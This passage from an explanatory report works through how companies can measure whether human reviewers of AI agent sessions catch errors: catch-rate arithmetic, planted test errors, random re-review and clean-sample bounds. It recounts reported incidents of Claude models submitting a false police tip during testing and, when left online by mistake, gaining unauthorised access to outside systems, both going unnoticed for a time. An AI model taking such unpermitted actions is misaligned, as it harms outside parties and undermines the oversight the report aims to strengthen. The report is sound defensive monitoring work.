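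A company that knows its typical loss from an error can use the rule to calculate the largest drop in the catch rate it can accept. If an error costs $10,000 and 5% of sessions contain one, the limit is 32 ÷ (0.05 × 10,000), or 6.4 percentage points. The controlled user studies can't show whether a condensed view stays within that limit, because their results for wrong answers were uncertain by at least 25 percentage points in either direction.

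### When reviewers have a fixed number of minutes

Many companies will have a fixed amount of reviewing time and far more sessions than it can cover. Suppose the reviewers have 400 minutes a day. They can do 10 full reviews and catch an average of 10 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.35 errors, or do 50 condensed reviews and catch 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25. With condensed reviews, they catch more than three times as many errors per day, although they miss more per session.

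With plenty of sessions to choose from, the condensed view catches more errors whenever

condensed catch rate ÷ condensed minutes > full catch rate ÷ full minutes

In this example, the condensed view's catch rate could drop to 14% before reviewers caught only as many errors as with full reviews. But if the condensed view saved only 22% of the time, reviewers could cover about 13 sessions and catch about 0.32 errors, slightly fewer than with full reviews.

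The answer also changes if the company has few sessions. With only 10 a day, reviewers have time to watch them all in full and catch 0.35 errors on average. With condensed reviews of the same 10, they would catch 0.25 and have 320 minutes left. They couldn't use that time to catch more errors, because there are no more sessions to review. The time could still be valuable for other work, in which case the break-even loss is the right test.

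With 20 sessions a day, a mixture of full and condensed reviews catches the most errors. Seven full and 13 condensed reviews take 384 minutes and catch 0.57 errors, compared with 0.50 for 20 condensed reviews and 0.35 for 10 full ones.

### When a few sessions carry most of the loss

Counting errors treats a $500 mistake and a $50,000 mistake as equal. Suppose five of the company's 50 daily sessions handle large transfers. An error costs $50,000 in those five and $500 in the other 45. The error frequency and catch rates are the same as before.

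| How reviewers spend the 400 minutes | Errors caught | Losses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed review of all 50 sessions | 1.25 | $6,810 |
| Full review of the 5 large-transfer sessions and 5 others | 0.35 | $8,840 |
| Full review of the 5 large-transfer sessions, condensed review of 25 others | 0.80 | $9,060 |

Reviewing every session in condensed form catches the most errors, but their total cost is the lowest of the policies compared. The mixed policy catches the errors with the highest total cost, even though it leaves 20 ordinary sessions unreviewed.

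The company should also fully review a few randomly chosen ordinary sessions, because otherwise it can't tell what the condensed reviews miss. Suppose two ordinary sessions each day get both a condensed review and a full review by someone else. The full reviews take 80 minutes, so reviewers can cover only 15 ordinary sessions instead of 25. The expected losses they catch fall by about $115 a day, or just over 1%, a small price for learning whether the assumed catch rates are close to right.

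For the policy to work, the company has to identify high-stakes sessions before anyone reviews them. It could use facts from its own records, such as the total paid, a change to a supplier's bank details or a deletion. The agent's summary is unreliable for this because it may leave out the action that made the session risky. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a second person also review consequential actions. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work.

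### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A rule based on payments would miss serious actions that involve no money. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

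For 72 days of the 81-day delay, no one at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

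The case Fortune reported shows that an agent's unwanted action can remain in the logs for more than two months before the company running the agent finds it. Fortune's account doesn't explain the delay or mention condensed views, so the case is not evidence that a condensed view hid the tip.

The case also shows how hard it is to list risky actions in advance. Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, logging in to sites, opening accounts, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to its report as quoted by Bot Mutiny. A company that used the same list to choose sessions for full review could also miss form submissions. Choosing sessions at random gives each one some chance of review, even if nobody foresaw the problem.

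*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and reports that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. But a company shouldn't estimate its loss per error from one case that ended well. In that case a tip was marked as spam, but if it hadn't been, detectives might have spent time on it and a grieving family might have had false hope. Those harms would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little.

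Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is sensible when the catch rate is unknown, because an agent can't send a false tip without internet access, but the block has to work. In four earlier incidents, a configuration mistake left Claude models online during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

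Anthropic's search for those incidents used a quick first pass followed by closer review, though software did both steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

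The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The four known incidents therefore served as a small test of the wider search, which found them all. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the search, so they may have been easier to find than an incident nobody had thought of.

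### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can run a larger and more deliberate test by planting errors itself. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They don't report how many errors reviewers catch.

The company could plant the wrong payment by copying a correct session and changing 1,850 to 1,580 in both the screenshots and the action log. The real payment would stay correct. Some reviewers would then see the full recording and others the condensed view, without knowing which sessions the company had altered.

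The company should plant the error before the software chooses the frames. Otherwise the test would measure only whether reviewers notice errors on the screen, and would ignore the chance that the software drops them. Suppose the company plants 90 errors, the condensed views show 60 of them (a show rate of 67%), and reviewers catch 45 of those 60 (a notice rate of 75%). The catch rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Better frame selection alone could raise it to at most 75%, and better reviewing of the same frames could raise it to at most 67%.

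By the formula used for the user studies, telling a 70% catch rate from a 50% one takes about 90 planted errors per view. Reviewing the altered sessions would take 60 hours in the full view and 12 in the condensed view. These sessions also have to be mixed with many unaltered ones, because people notice a larger share of errors when errors are common. If one session in 20 were altered, the test would need 1,800 sessions per view. Most of those could be sessions that reviewers had to check anyway, but the test might take months.

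Planted errors can also be unrepresentative. Someone who invents an error may make it more obvious than a real one, and can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Reusing errors from past sessions partly solves this problem. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know their job depends on finding planted errors may learn to look for signs of tampering instead of mistakes in the agent's work.

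Mitchell and colleagues also suggest warning signs that are easier to measure. Reviewers may be losing concentration if they get faster while approving the same share of sessions, or if they don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. A company could check for the second sign by counting how often reviewers open the full recording of a high-value session. These signs can't replace a measured catch rate, because reviewers may also get faster through practice.

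### Reviewing a random sample again

Re-reviewing real sessions can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The company picks sessions at random from those that have had a condensed review, and a second person checks the full recordings. The second reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, so that it doesn't influence them.

Suppose the company re-reviews 400 sessions. The condensed reviews found errors in 10 of them and the full reviews found errors in 14, with seven sessions on both lists. The condensed view caught seven of the 14 that the full review found, or 50%. The full review caught seven of the 10 that the condensed view found, or 70%. If the two reviews miss errors independently, the number of sessions with an error is about

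10 × 14 ÷ 7 = 20

Neither reviewer found four of those (at least one reviewer found 7 + 3 + 7 = 17, which leaves about 3).

With this method, fully reviewing 400 sessions would take the company 267 hours, spread over 200 working days at two sessions a day. Planting errors gives an answer sooner for known kinds of error, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### What a clean sample can rule out

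The second reviewers may find no errors at all. If a share p of sessions contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

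p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The error rate could still be as high as 5% after 60 clean sessions, or 1% after 300. At 1%, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a year would have 100 bad ones.

This limit assumes that the full review finds every error. If it finds only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (c × n). With the 70% catch rate from the example, the limit after 300 clean sessions is about 1.4%. If reviewers caught only 39% of errors, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding experiment, the limit would be about 2.6%. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of error, a clean sample of any size sets no limit on its rate.

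A small sample is also quite likely to show no errors even when the condensed view is missing some. With the invented figures, about 2.6% of the sessions that pass a condensed review contain an error. If a full review catches 70% of those errors, re-reviewing 60 of these sessions would find no errors about a third of the time. A manager could easily take that result as proof that the condensed view was safe.

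The sample must also come from the agent the company uses now. Three hundred full reviews take 200 hours, or 150 working days at two a day, and the developer may well replace the underlying model in that time. Clean sessions from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so after a major update the company should start a new count and review more sessions in full until it has enough.
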